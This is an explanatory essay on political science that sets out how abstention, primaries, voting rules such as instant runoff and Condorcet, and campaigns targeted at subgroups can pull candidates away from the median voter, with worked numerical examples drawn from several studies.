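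Mobilisation, or getting a supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, counts for less than persuasion. A voter who switches from the rival changes the lead by two votes, because the rival loses one and the candidate gains one, whereas a mobilised supporter changes it by one.

In the earlier example, a candidate at 0.6 faces a rival at −0.2 on the bell curve, and 42% of citizens prefer the candidate. If there are 1,000 citizens and 60% on each side vote, he loses by 252 votes to 348. He could tie by winning over 48 of the rival's voters. To tie through mobilisation alone, he would need 96 of the 168 supporters who stayed at home, which would raise turnout on his side to 83% while the rival's stayed at 60%.

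Bringing out two supporters may still cost less than converting one opponent, and a campaign with a good list of supporters might sensibly spend its money that way. Moving the platform outwards is a worse way to mobilise, because it gives the rival's supporters more reason to vote too. In the table, a candidate who moves from 0.25 to 0.15 gains no votes, while the rival's vote grows by more than a quarter.

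### Why alienation makes the median fragile

The return to the median depends on distant supporters being as easy to turn out as near ones. Suppose that a citizen votes only if the difference between her distances to the two candidates exceeds her cost of voting plus her distance from the nearer one. If the candidates are D apart, each draws votes from people up to D away on the side facing away from the rival and up to D/3 away on the side facing the rival. As long as neither candidate's support runs past the end of the line, each receives a total of 2D²/3 wherever they stand, and they tie.

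Wolf and Meir prove that any two platforms in the middle third of the line are then an equilibrium for candidates who maximise their lead. A candidate at 1/3 does as well as one at the median. If the candidates also care slightly about their vote totals, they settle at the edges, 1/3 and 2/3.

Even outside the zone, a candidate loses little vote share by taking an extreme position. Against a rival at the median, a candidate at 0.2 gets 32% of the votes cast in the benchmark and 48% with this much alienation.

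The exact ties depend on citizens being spread evenly along the line. A candidate who moves slightly away from the median falls behind if citizens are most concentrated at the centre, but gets ahead if they are sparser there than on either side. In the second case, the median is no longer an equilibrium. Wolf and Meir show by computer-assisted proof that for two electorates with most people near the ends, no pair of platforms is stable, because every position loses to some other.

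### Ledyard's contrary result

Ledyard (1984), in *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections*, let both platforms and turnout vary and found that candidates converge. His citizens also have a cost of voting, but they multiply the difference between the candidates by the chance that their own vote will decide the election. Both candidates choose the same platform and nobody votes. Wolf and Meir's citizens behave as if their vote were decisive. A fixed discount for the small chance of being decisive would only scale turnout down in their benchmark, so the models differ because that chance changes with the platforms in Ledyard's.

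Valasek traces the convergence to a different assumption of Ledyard's, that each extra step away from a voter's position hurts more than the one before, as with the squared losses of the previous section. The difference between two candidates then matters most to the people furthest from the halfway point between them, so citizens at the ends have the strongest reason to vote, and a candidate can move inwards without losing their votes in particular. Valasek proves that candidates who care only about winning always converge unless people at the ends abstain from alienation.

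Valasek quotes the economist Martin Osborne, who was uncomfortable with this assumption because it implies that extremists care a great deal about small differences between moderates. It's at least as plausible that a revolutionary sees two centrists as much the same. If a voter's losses level off as candidates get further away, alienation is possible. Valasek finds that the candidates then still converge if opinion has a single hump, but that the median is not an equilibrium if there are two, because either candidate does better by moving towards one of them.

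Wolf and Meir find that abstention draws candidates who maximise their lead away from the median if people at the ends are alienated and few people are in the middle. The other model has the same condition, although its voters reason differently, and that agreement makes the condition more credible than either model alone would.

### Two-humped electorates and third parties

Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, simulate an electorate with two equal humps of opinion on a line from 0 to 1. Small third parties attract voters near each end. Each citizen may vote for either main candidate, vote for a third party or stay home, with probabilities that depend on her position and the candidates' positions. With the main candidates at 0.3 and 0.7, their formulas give a citizen at 0.5 a 36% chance of staying home. A citizen at 0.1 has a 44% chance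 of voting for the nearer main candidate, a 32% chance of staying home and a 20% chance of voting for a third party.

The candidates meet at the median if the two humps in the distribution of voter opinion are close together. If the humps are farther apart, the candidates take different positions between them, and if they are far enough apart, the candidates take positions outside them.

A simpler version of the model shows why. In it, everyone votes for the nearest of four parties. A main candidate at b competes with a third party further out, at 0, so her outermost voter is at b/2. She gains by moving outwards whenever there are more citizens around b/2 than around the halfway point between the main candidates. If each hump has a standard deviation of 0.1, the main candidates leave the median once the humps are about 0.31 apart. Beyond about 0.39, they stand further out than the humps.

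Jones and colleagues also ran the full model on two sets of American data. In a 2017 opinion survey the median was at about 0.42, and the candidates settled at 0.25 and 0.51. Among Twitter users the median was at about 0.57, and the candidates settled at 0.20 and 0.65, so the left-hand candidate was 0.37 from the median and the right-hand one only 0.08. Candidates in the model maximise their own vote totals, so a party can hold the position that wins it the most votes and still lose every election. The model's settings for how readily people abstain or defect are guesses meant to look plausible.

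The study has encouraged a misunderstanding of the theorem. Jones and colleagues write that polarisation is making the assumption of single-peaked preferences less relevant, and Dartmouth's *New Research Predicts Rising Political Polarization* (2022), their university's account of the work, describes the theorem as placing most voters in the middle. But each voter can have single-peaked preferences even when the distribution of voters has two peaks, and those two peaks matter in this model only because people can abstain or vote for a third party.

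### Loyal partisans

Party loyalty can draw candidates away from the median even if they want only to win and many voters are in the centre. Adams, Brunell and colleagues (2010), in *Why candidate divergence should be expected to be just as great*, model a voter whose liking for a candidate falls with the square of the distance between them, rises by a fixed amount if the candidate belongs to her party, and depends partly on chance. She votes for the candidate she likes better, but abstains if she doesn't like him enough. The candidates maximise their lead.

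In the main example used by Adams and colleagues, Democrats have a mean position of 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and Republicans a mean of 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The weights for policy and party loyalty are in line with estimates from American elections. If the parties are equally large and there are no independents, the candidates' best positions are 3.28 and 4.72. Each candidate then gets the votes of 22.8% of the electorate, and 54.4% stay at home. If a third of the electorate are independents, the best positions are 3.43 and 4.57. The combined electorate in the main example has no dip at 4, so a thin centre cannot be the cause of the gap between the candidates.

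Suppose, as an extreme case, that partisans never vote for the other side and turn out only if they approve of their own candidate. A Democrat's platform then has no effect on Republicans. Converting one would change the lead by two votes, but nothing she offers will win them over, and their turnout depends on the Republican candidate. Apart from independents, the only people who respond to her platform are Democrats deciding whether to vote.

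The advantage of standing closer to the base is modest in this example. By the same formula, a Democrat who moved from 3.28 to the median while the Republican stayed at 4.72 would trail by about 1.4% of the electorate, or roughly 3% of the votes cast. A Democrat who moved out to 2 would trail by about 4% of the electorate. A candidate still loses votes by moving to the extreme, but the losses begin at a point nearer to the party's own supporters than to the median voter.

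Adams and colleagues also find the candidates furthest apart where the parties are evenly matched, which contradicts the common belief that close contests produce moderates. The distance is 1.44 in an evenly split district and 0.98 where one party has 80% of the partisans. Most of the difference comes from the weaker party's candidate, who moves towards the other side because her own party has too few supporters to be worth courting. The stronger party's candidate stands closer to her own partisans than she would in an even district, as Highton and Stone found in real House races.

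Adams, Merrill and Grofman (2009), in *Candidate Strategies with Voter Abstention in U.S. Presidential Elections*, fitted a model with both kinds of abstention to surveys from the elections of 1980, 1984, 1988, 1996 and 2000. In every election, both major candidates could gain by taking positions apart from each other, and they had more to gain when their parties' supporters were further apart. But the best positions in the model were closer together than the positions voters attributed to the actual candidates, even when the model allowed voters to discount candidates' promises. Turnout can therefore account for only part of the distance between real candidates.

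How much turnout weakens the limit depends on how many people stay home because their own party's candidate is too far from them. Adams, Brunell and colleagues cite several studies that find substantial numbers of such Americans. Weisberg and Grofman, in *Candidate Evaluations and Turnout*, found that the candidates themselves caused very little abstention in the 1976 presidential election. Highton and Stone's evidence also points to a small effect, since the partisans they studied hardly reacted to their own candidate's distance from them. However, they examined which candidate people voted for, so their data would not include alienated supporters who stayed home.

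## The case that primaries and voting rules favour candidates away from the median

The median voter can choose only between the candidates on the ballot. In the United States, each party usually picks its candidate in a primary, an earlier election among its own supporters. If the theorem holds in each of these votes, each party nominates someone close to its own median voter. The candidate closer to the median voter of the whole electorate then wins the general election, though both candidates may be far from that voter's position.

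### Two medians

Suppose that, of the same seven voters at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, those at 6, 7 and 8 vote in the right-hand party's primary. Their median is 7. Two candidates want the nomination, one at 7 and one at 5. The voters at 7 and 8 prefer the first and the voter at 6 is indifferent, so the candidate at 7 wins. If the left-hand party has nominated someone at 2, the candidate at 7 then loses the general election by three votes to four, whereas the candidate at 5 would have won by four to three.

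The party could avoid this defeat in two ways. The nominee could move from 7 to 5 after the primary, if voters forgot or forgave what he said during it. Or the primary voters could nominate the candidate at 5, since all three of them prefer a policy of 5 to a policy of 2. The two-median problem therefore arises only if nominees can't reposition and primary voters back their favourite without considering who can win. Hall and Snyder (2015), in *Candidate Ideology and Electoral Success*, summarise older models that add uncertainty about the general election. In those models, candidates move away from the general median and towards the median of their own primary, as long as the two parties' voters differ and the primaries are contested.

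On the bell curve used in earlier sections, if a party's primary voters are a fair sample of everyone on its side of the centre, their median is 0.67 standard deviations from the middle. The gap is smaller for the larger party in a lopsided district. If it has 65% of the voters, its median is only about 0.45 standard deviations from the district's. Safe districts can therefore elect members of Congress who are far from the national median but not very far from their own district's.

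Safe seats are also where the primary matters most. Cerrone (2026) calculates in *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans* that primaries decided 87% of the 2024 congressional races, and that about 7% of voters took part in those primaries. Independents made up 39% of American adults but 11% of voters in those primaries. Cerrone writes for Unite America, which campaigns to change the primary system, and the comparison with all adults favours its case because many adults don't vote in November either.

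### Welch's model of four trapped candidates

*Mutual Party Extremism* (Welch, 2026) models elections in which candidates keep the same position in the primary and the general election. Two Democrats and two Republicans, who care only about winning the seat, simultaneously choose positions on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Each citizen supports the nearest of the four candidates in that candidate's party primary, and the nearer nominee in the general election. A citizen d steps from her candidate votes with probability (1 − τ)^d, where τ is the turnout decay. Welch mostly sets τ at 0.25, so turnout is 100% among citizens who share their candidate's position, 75% among those one step away and 56% among those two steps away.

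The number of voters at position k is proportional to

(1 − α)·100 + α·10·|k|,

where α measures polarisation. At 0 every position has the same number of voters, and at 1 the centre is empty and the ends are fullest. At 0.001 there are 99.93 voters at each end for every 99.90 in the centre, a dip that no survey could detect. Yet this electorate can sustain both Democrats at −2 and both Republicans at +2, with each of the four having one chance in four of winning the seat.

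To see why no candidate moves, suppose one Democrat shifts from −2 to −1. Against a Republican at +2, she would win the general election with 55% of the vote. But she must first win the primary against the other Democrat, who is still at −2. She gets all the voters at −1 and three quarters of those at 0, while the other Democrat gets all the voters at −2 and three quarters of those at −3. They would tie if every position had the same number of voters, but there are slightly fewer in the middle, so she loses by 174.84 votes to 174.87. Moving out to −3 also fails, because the other Democrat then gets everyone from −2 to −1 and some of the centre. Both Democrats would gain by moving in together, but one who moves in alone loses the primary. Welch calls this the primary trap.

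The main result depends on that exact tie. The colleague's margin is about one vote in 11,000, so any uncertainty about turnout would give the moderate nearly an even chance of the nomination. She would win the seat if nominated, so her overall chance would also be close to one half, double her chance at −2. The trap is much more robust when the electorate is clearly polarised. At α = 0.85, the colleague beats her with about 64% of the primary vote.

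The same voters can also produce moderate candidates. For any α between 0 and 0.80, there are stable outcomes with all four candidates at the centre, or with the parties one step either side of it, and the model does not determine which outcome occurs. On a finer line of 1,001 positions, evenly spread voters can sustain candidates anywhere from the centre to about halfway to the ends, but even the smallest dip in the number of voters in the middle rules out the fully centrist outcome. Falling turnout matters less than the discussion of alienation might suggest. The outcome at −2 and +2 remains stable even if everyone votes, and only the one at −3 and +3 requires citizens far from the candidates to stay at home.

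A candidate gains from moving toward her primary voters only if she can still win the general election. If the Republicans stood at +1, a Democrat at −2 would get 45% of the general-election vote and lose, so pleasing the primary voters would gain her nothing. "Extremism on one side requires extremism on the other side," Welch told UCLA Anderson Review (*A Small Shift in Voter Composition in Primaries Could Push the US*).

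Welch's most hopeful result comes from this dependence. He starts with α at 0.90 on both sides and lowers it to 0.89 on the right. The Republican now wins the general election between −2 and +2, which had been tied. Both Democrats' chances fall to zero, and the old outcome gives way to new ones. In one, all four candidates stand at +1. In another, the Democrats stand at +1 and beat Republicans who are still at +2. Welch calls this "moderation export" because the Democrats' own voters have not changed.

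The size of the effect is an artefact of the formula. Lowering α on the right shifts voters there towards the centre, but it also adds voters at every position. The right ends up with about 3% more voters than the left, which tips the election in the seven-position example. If we scale the right back to its former size but keep its flatter shape, the nominees at −2 and +2 tie again and the extreme outcome survives.

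The jump to +1 is also hard to make, because a Democrat who tried it alone would lose the primary to the colleague at −2 by about 28 votes to 70. If only registered Democrats may vote in the Democratic primary, or if voters are loyal enough to their party, Welch finds that the Democrats stay at −2 and lose every time. The median voter still benefits because the more moderate Republicans win, but the Democrats do not become more moderate. The UCLA Anderson Review article describes the trigger as a 1% shift in who votes in a party's primary, but Welch changes the whole electorate on one side of the centre, which would be much harder for a reformer to achieve.

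### What primary voters want and know

In *On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates*, Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues (2020) combined official turnout records with five surveys from 2008 to 2014. They found that primary voters had much the same policy views and backgrounds as other voters in their party, whether or not the primary was open to everyone. This contradicts the assumption behind most complaints about primaries, that only zealots vote in them. The two-median problem remains, however, because even a perfectly representative Republican primary electorate has a median well to the right of the country's.

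Burden and Kim, in *Differing Voter Criteria and Primary Polarization*, accept that primary voters are no more extreme than their fellow partisans, though they note that other work on congressional primaries disagrees. They suggest that primary voters care more about the issues. Using national surveys from six presidential elections between 1988 and 2020, they estimated how strongly opinions on four issues predicted people's presidential vote, after allowing for party loyalty. Opinions on abortion predicted the vote about 1.4 times as strongly among people who had voted in a primary as among those who had not, and opinions on government spending about 1.7 times as strongly. The differences on health insurance and aid to Black Americans were too small to be sure of. The pattern appeared only in elections from 2008 onwards and was clearest among Republicans.

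If this carries over to primaries, it strengthens the pull towards the party's median, because a voter who gives policy more weight needs a larger non-policy advantage before she will accept a candidate further from her. However, Burden and Kim measured how these people voted in November and what they thought of the president, not how they choose between two members of their own party. In that choice, they may not know enough to act on their views.

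*Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice*, a panel study of the 2024 elections, followed 31,254 respondents in 27 congressional districts through four rounds of interviews covering both the primary and the general election. People who learned that they agreed with a candidate on an issue became about 14 percentage points more likely to vote for that candidate, and those who learned that they disagreed became about 14 points less likely. The effect was about the same in both elections, but primary voters were less likely to know which candidate was closest to their views, because they couldn't use party labels as a good hint the way voters can in November.

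If primary voters can't tell the candidates apart, the party's median voter has little control over the nomination, which may go to the candidate with the best endorsements or the most money. That nominee could be on either side of the party's median. Ignorance in primaries therefore explains why nominees stray from the general electorate's median, but it doesn't imply that they stray as far as primary voters would like.

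### What extremism earns

Hall and Snyder tested whether more extreme candidates do better in primaries, using House races without an incumbent from 1980 to 2010. They estimated each candidate's position from the donors who gave during the primary, and measured how much more moderate each candidate was than the most extreme person in the same contest. A candidate who was one standard deviation more moderate got about one percentage point less of the primary vote and was 2.5 to 6 points less likely to win, depending on the method used to score donors. The same difference in moderation reduced the chance of winning by 4 to 11 points for Republicans and by 1 to 3 points for Democrats, though the Democratic estimate was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

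Extremists did no better in states and years with low turnout, which goes against the idea that small primary electorates favour them. The comparison between closed primaries and other kinds was too imprecise to be conclusive. Hall and Snyder think even the small advantage they found is probably exaggerated, because their data leaves out candidates with too few donors to score, who are mostly fringe figures who lose. General elections favoured moderates by at least as much as primaries favoured extremists, so the people elected to Congress were no more extreme than those who lost along the way, and were clearly more moderate on two of the four ways of scoring candidates.

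A moderate in Welch's model is certain to lose the primary, whereas a real moderate's chance of winning it falls by only a few percentage points. Moderation would often be worth that loss, since her better chance in the general election would make up for it. The comparison isn't quite fair to Welch, though, because both of a party's candidates take the same position in his equilibrium. A study of the differences between them would find no effect even if the primary had pushed both away from the median. Hall and Snyder concede that primaries might make the whole field more extreme while voters pick the more moderate of those who run. They think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

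Fear of a primary challenge may influence members of Congress even if they never face one. Brookings' *What We Know About the 2024 Democratic and Republican Parties* reports that very few challenges to incumbents succeed, but that members act in advance because they fear one. This is plausible but hard to test, because a threat that works leaves no contest to observe. In the 144 primaries where Hall and Snyder could score both an incumbent and a challenger, the challengers were not reliably more extreme, although one would expect them to be if the threat came mainly from the party's extreme wing.

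Extreme nominees also face a funding disadvantage in the general election. When the more extreme of two candidates narrowly won a primary for Congress (1980 to 2022) or a state legislature (1996 to 2022), the party's share of general-election donations was about 7 percentage points lower than when the more moderate one narrowly won. Where the two candidates were furthest apart, the loss was 18 to 19 points. Corporate political action committees, which give to gain access to whoever wins, penalised extremists nearly three times as heavily as individual donors did. Extreme nominees therefore have less money to buy the non-policy advantage they need, though the loss was smaller in safe districts and has shrunk by almost half since 2000.

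### Three candidates and one seat

Primaries can eliminate a centrist before the median voter can choose her. Voting rules can do the same when three or more candidates stand. Suppose that 36% of voters like the left-hand candidate best, 30% the centre candidate and 34% the right-hand one, and that voters on either side prefer the centre candidate to the one on the opposite side. The median voter supports the centre candidate, since only 36% of voters are to the left of the centre candidate's supporters and 34% are to their right.

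Plurality and instant-runoff voting can both defeat a centre candidate who would beat each rival head-to-head. In one example, 36% of voters put the left candidate first, 34% the right and 30% the centre, and voters on the left and right all put the centre second. The centre would beat the left by 64% to 36% and the right by 66% to 34%. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, the left wins with 36%. Instant-runoff voting, often called ranked-choice voting, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice. Once the centre is eliminated, the left wins by 51% to 49% if the centre's voters split evenly, but the right wins if it gets more than 16 of the centre's 30 percentage points.

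If voters follow the bell curve and a centrist faces rivals about 0.77 away on either side, the centrist gets 30% of first choices and comes last. By the formula for non-policy advantages, a candidate at 0.77 would need an advantage of about 0.6 to beat the centrist one to one, 15 times the 0.04 used as an example for that formula. With a third candidate on the other side, the same candidate needs no advantage to finish ahead of the centrist.

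A Condorcet rule elects whichever candidate beats each of the others head to head. In this example, that is the centre candidate, as Black's theorem implies. Something similar happened in Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House. Nick Begich, a Republican placed between the Democrat Mary Peltola and his fellow Republican Sarah Palin, would have beaten either of them head to head. But he had the fewest first choices, so the instant runoff eliminated him, and Peltola beat Palin.

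Vote splitting can also help moderate candidates. FiftyPlusOne reported that in several crowded Illinois primaries in 2026, progressive candidates divided their supporters, and some more moderate candidates won with less than half the vote. Plurality voting hurts whichever part of the political spectrum has too many candidates, and in a primary that is sometimes the part farther from the centre.

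McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, estimated how much the voting rule affects the winner's distance from the median voter in realistic electorates. They placed voters in each state on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 by how liberal or conservative they called themselves in a large national survey. In the main version, they moved most self-described middle-of-the-road voters towards the party they leaned to, which gave the electorate two peaks. They then simulated 100,000 elections per state, each with four candidates drawn at random from the voters. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median across all states.

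| Voters' behaviour | Instant runoff | Condorcet | Instant-runoff winner further out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank everyone, all vote, know all positions | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Rank only candidates near them | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Also abstain and misjudge positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

The gap almost vanishes because the Condorcet winners get worse. A centrist wins head-to-head contests with second-choice support from voters at the two ends, and she loses that support if they leave her off their ballots. In the three-way example, many voters would have to do this to beat her, since she still wins if voters making up more than 6 of the right's 34 points and more than 4 of the left's 36 rank her second. A centrist with fewer first-choice supporters can lose far fewer second choices before she is beaten, and such centrists are common in two-humped electorates.

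Other ways of counting the same ballots do somewhat better. In the most realistic version, either the Borda count or Bucklin voting came closest to the median on average in 50 of the 51 jurisdictions, counting the District of Columbia. The Borda count gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, and Bucklin voting adds in second and then third choices until someone has a majority. But the simulation places candidates at random, so the results show which candidate each rule would elect from a given field, not where candidates would choose to stand if they knew the rule.

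Candidates would adapt, though not necessarily by moving towards the median. McCune and colleagues point out that under a Condorcet rule Peltola and Palin could have moved to Begich's position or asked their supporters to rank nobody else. Palin made that request under the instant runoff, where it had little point, and 36% of her voters complied. If about 8,500 more of her supporters had done so, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner instead of Begich.

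## The case that targeting subgroups weakens the limit

In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign sent African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. In 2004, George W. Bush's campaign used direct mail to tell evangelical households that he opposed gay marriage. The textbook model excludes such appeals because each candidate has one platform that every voter sees.

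A candidate who addresses groups separately can promise the most to the groups that switch their votes most readily, tell each group a different part of the truth, or make promises where mainly supporters will hear them. With any of these tactics, the candidate can beat an opponent who stands at the median. Whether the winning policy is also extreme depends on conditions that differ from case to case.

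### Groups that respond more

In probabilistic voting models, each voter leans towards one of the candidates, out of habit or trust, and some lean more strongly than others. Candidates know how these leanings are spread within each group but not how any one person feels. A group's responsiveness is the share of its members who switch when a candidate's platform becomes slightly better for them. It is high where many members barely lean either way.

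Let a group have a share s of the electorate, an ideal point b and responsiveness r, and let losses grow with the square of distance. If a candidate at x moves right by a small amount d, the loss of each member of the group shrinks by 2(b − x)d, or grows if b is to the left of x. The candidate gains that amount times r times s in votes. Adding up the groups, the move pays as long as the sum of s·r·(b − x) is positive, so the candidate stops at

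x = sum of (s·r·b) ÷ sum of (s·r).

The best platform is an average of the groups' ideal points, in which each group counts by its size times its responsiveness. The rival does the same calculation and chooses the same platform. Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, a set of lecture notes, derives a general version that also covers policies with several dimensions. Take three groups:

| Ideal point | Share of voters | Responsiveness | Weight | Weight × ideal point |
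|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| +1 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| All | 100% | | 1.50 | +0.35 |

Both candidates converge, as in the textbook model, but at about +0.23 (0.35 ÷ 1.50) rather than at the median voter's position of 0.

A candidate at +0.23 beats a rival at the median, 0. Suppose that a responsiveness of 1 means that a policy gain of one unit wins over 10% of a group, that a responsiveness of 3 means 30%, and that voters would otherwise split evenly. The candidate at +0.23 gains 3.1% of the electorate from the group on the right, loses 2.1% from the group on the left and 0.2% from the group in the middle, and wins by 50.8% to 49.2%. Everyone at the median prefers the rival's platform, but few prefer it strongly enough to override their personal leanings.

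If all three groups were equally responsive, the platform would be the mean of the ideal points, −0.15. The platform therefore depends on how far voters are from the centre. Moving the group at +1 to +2 would shift the platform from 0.23 to 0.73, whereas moving the outermost voter from 8 to 10 in the seven-voter example changed nothing. The platform is sensitive to distance because the losses are squared. If losses grew in proportion to distance, the best platform would be a weighted median. A group at +1 would then not move the platform at all if its responsiveness were below 3, and would pull it all the way to +1 if its responsiveness were above 3.

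*Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) applies this kind of model to promises of money. Two parties promise taxes and transfers to different groups, and each party's budget must balance. If the parties knew exactly how every voter felt, any promise could be beaten, because the rival could take a little from one person, share it among everyone else and win all their votes. If the parties are uncertain enough about voters' personal leanings, there is a stable outcome in which both promise the same thing. If voters value money alike and differ only in the strength of their party leanings, both parties give most per head to the groups with the weakest leanings. When the poor lean to one party and the rich to the other, people with middle incomes end up better off after taxes than either group.

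That outcome favours the political middle, so it is hardly extreme. Responsiveness can produce an extreme policy only if the people most willing to switch parties want something far from the median. A group that cares intensely about a single issue and little about parties would fit. If the strongest partisans are also the people furthest out, which seems the more common case, responsiveness moves the platform toward the median. If the middle group in the table has a responsiveness of 3 and the two outer groups 1, the platform is −0.09, closer to the median than it would be if everyone counted equally. Moving a platform far from the median also takes a large difference in responsiveness. The quarter of voters at +1 would have to be 6.2 times as responsive as everyone else to bring it to +0.5.

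However, Persson (2020) points out in *Electoral Competition and Voter Behavior* that groups also gain influence in the same way if they are well informed, have high turnout or are organised to fund campaigns. Such groups may well hold views far from the centre. Persson also shows that when the government can spend on each group separately, a group's size doesn't affect how much it gets per head, because a large group has more votes but costs more to please. If the benefit of spending rises with its logarithm, a group that is three times as responsive as another gets three times as much per head, even if it makes up only 2% of voters. A small group can therefore get a policy that almost nobody else would choose, though it takes up little of the budget.

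Squintani attributes the weighted average to candidates who maximise their share of the vote, and shows that candidates who maximise their chance of winning converge on the expected median instead. But Persson obtains the weighted average from candidates who maximise their chance of winning. The more important difference seems to be that voters in Squintani's second model care only about policy. How much influence the median voter loses therefore depends on how much people vote for reasons other than policy.

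In all of these models the two candidates make the same offer. Dixit and Londregan (1994), in *The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics*, find that the offers may differ if each party is better at delivering favours to its own supporters. A party may then favour its core groups, as the old city machines did, or in some circumstances tax them to buy the support of others. If both parties are equally good at delivering favours to every group, they court the same responsive groups in the centre.

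### A different truth for each group

Candidates can also give different groups different information. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) models a challenger who runs against a known status quo at 0. The challenger's policy, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and only he knows it. He can tell each voter a different range for x, as long as the range includes the true value, so he can withhold information but can't lie. Voters understand this and interpret his messages accordingly.

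Suppose 30% of voters have their ideal point at −0.2, 40% at 0 and 30% at 0.4, all with squared losses. The median voter already has her ideal policy, 0. The challenger can never win over the group at 0, so he needs both of the others. If voters knew his policy x, the left-hand group would accept any x between −0.4 and 0 and the right-hand group any x between 0 and 0.8, so only x = 0 would suit both.

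A public message cannot help the challenger. A voter with ideal point v gains 2vx − x² if a challenger at position x replaces the status quo. If she is unsure of x, her expected gain is 2v times the average value of x, minus the average of x². The left-hand group therefore gains only if the average of x is negative, and the right-hand group only if it is positive. A public message gives everyone the same information and so the same expected average, which means at least one group will not support him.

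With private messages, the averages can differ between the groups. The challenger tells the left-hand group whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and the right-hand group whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.8.

| Group | Range the group hears | Average of x | Average of x² | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, ideal −0.2 | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 |
| Right, ideal 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 |

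Both groups are just willing to vote for him, and trimming the far end of each range slightly would make them clearly prefer him. He wins whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time. With a public message he would never win. If x is 0.1, both messages are true and he wins 60% of the vote. The right-hand group is better off, but the left-hand group gets a policy 0.3 from its ideal instead of 0.2, and the median voter is also worse off.

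The voters in this example allow for what the challenger leaves out, and on average each group breaks even. If he sent a vaguer message than they expected, they would assume the worst and reject him. The model therefore already accounts for the objection that sensible voters discount what a campaign doesn't show them. This discounting limits how wide the ranges can be, but it doesn't remove his advantage.

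In the example, the winning challenger is never more than 0.4 from the median. If the right-hand group moves out from 0.4 to 0.5, he wins with any x between −0.5 and about 0.18, and his chance of winning rises to 34%. A more extreme group on the right lets a more left-wing challenger win because people far from the status quo are more dissatisfied with it and will accept a riskier alternative. With groups at −0.5 and 0.5, the same method lets him win anywhere between those two points. In each case the winner is no further from the median than the more extreme of the two groups he persuades. An extreme result therefore requires large groups far from the median on both sides, as in a polarised electorate, and it is impossible if a majority wants exactly the status quo.

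The result also depends on why people vote. Titova's voters want to back the candidate they think is better, whatever the outcome. A voter who cared only about the outcome would consider only the cases where her vote could change it. For someone in the right-hand group, those are the cases where the left-hand group has also said yes, which means that x is between −0.4 and 0.2. The average of x is then −0.1, so she should say no. Titova proves that the challenger can't win over two opposed groups who all reason like this, but that he sometimes can if voters put even a little weight on expressing their own view. In a mass election few people work out when their vote would be decisive, so this objection applies more to committees than to electorates.

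The strategy also needs facts voters can check, such as a voting record or a published plan. Titova notes that targeting cannot swing these elections if campaigns can claim anything they like, because voters then have no reason to believe the claims.

With several issues, a candidate can mislead people more simply. In *Online Political Microtargeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues warn that a party could present itself to different people as a one-issue party. Suppose three equal groups each want a different favour, which would give that group a gain of 3 and every other voter a loss of 2. A candidate who openly promised all three would leave everyone worse off by 1, and would lose. If each group hears only about its own favour, it expects to gain 3, and he wins every vote. A voter who suspects he has made the other two promises will still support him if she thinks the chance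 is below three in four.

### Promises that mainly supporters hear

During the 2004 Republican convention, the Bush campaign held an invitation-only rally for Christian conservatives, at which a senator set out an agenda quite unlike the one in the televised speeches. *Strategic Extremism* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro, 2005) offers an explanation for why such promises help even parties that care only about winning.

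In Glaeser and colleagues' model, as in Wolf and Meir's, voting has a cost, and parties that maximise their lead settle at the median if everyone sees the platforms. But Glaeser and colleagues assume that a share h of a party's own side learns of its promise, and a smaller share k of everyone else does. Voters who don't hear the promise rely on what they expected the party to say.

Losses are squared, so a small step to the right by a party at R changes its lead, among the people at any position x who hear of it, in proportion to x − R. Listeners to the right of R become readier to vote for the party, and those to the left become readier to vote against it. The two effects cancel when R equals the average ideal point of the party's audience. With a perfectly mixed audience, that is the centre. If the party's own side is everyone to the right of the centre, the audience leans right and

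R = (h − k)/(h + k) × the average distance of voters from the centre.

On the bell curve used in earlier sections, voters are on average 0.8 from the centre, which gives these platforms:

| Own side who hear | Other side who hear | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 75% | none | 0.80 |

Targeting moves a party's platform away from the median only if some supporters are unsure whether to vote, because the gain comes from turnout, and the party's own side hears more of its message than the other side does. Adding a block of people who always vote brings the platform back towards the median.

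However, a party doesn't gain votes by going to the extreme in this model. Its opponents can't hear what it promises its private audience, but they know the audience exists and guess the promise correctly. If only one party has such an audience, that party moves away from the median and loses to its rival, which stays there. Glaeser and colleagues point out that each party would prefer to give up its private channel, since it could then credibly stay in the middle. An extreme policy wins if both parties have private audiences on opposite sides, so that their platforms are equally far from the median, or if both parties are better at reaching the same side. If conservatives hear more from both parties, perhaps because they attend churches where both campaign, both platforms move to the right and the median voter has no moderate to choose.

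The result is worse for the median voter if those who miss the promise go on believing, wrongly, that the party is in the centre. The party can then beat a centrist rival while standing up to twice as far from the centre as the table shows. When 60% of its own side and 40% of the other side hear the promise, that limit is 0.32.

Glaeser and colleagues use religion as evidence. A party can address churchgoers privately, but a very small church has few votes and a very large one is no longer distinct from the public, so religion should divide politics most where about half the population attends. In surveys of about 112,000 people around the world, religious belief predicted right-wing views most strongly where roughly 45% of people went to services at least monthly. The link was close to zero in Norway, where few people attend, and in the Philippines, where most do. The pattern fits the model,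 but other explanations could also produce it, because any issue divides an electorate most when both camps are large. The surveys also measured voters' opinions, while the model is about parties' platforms.

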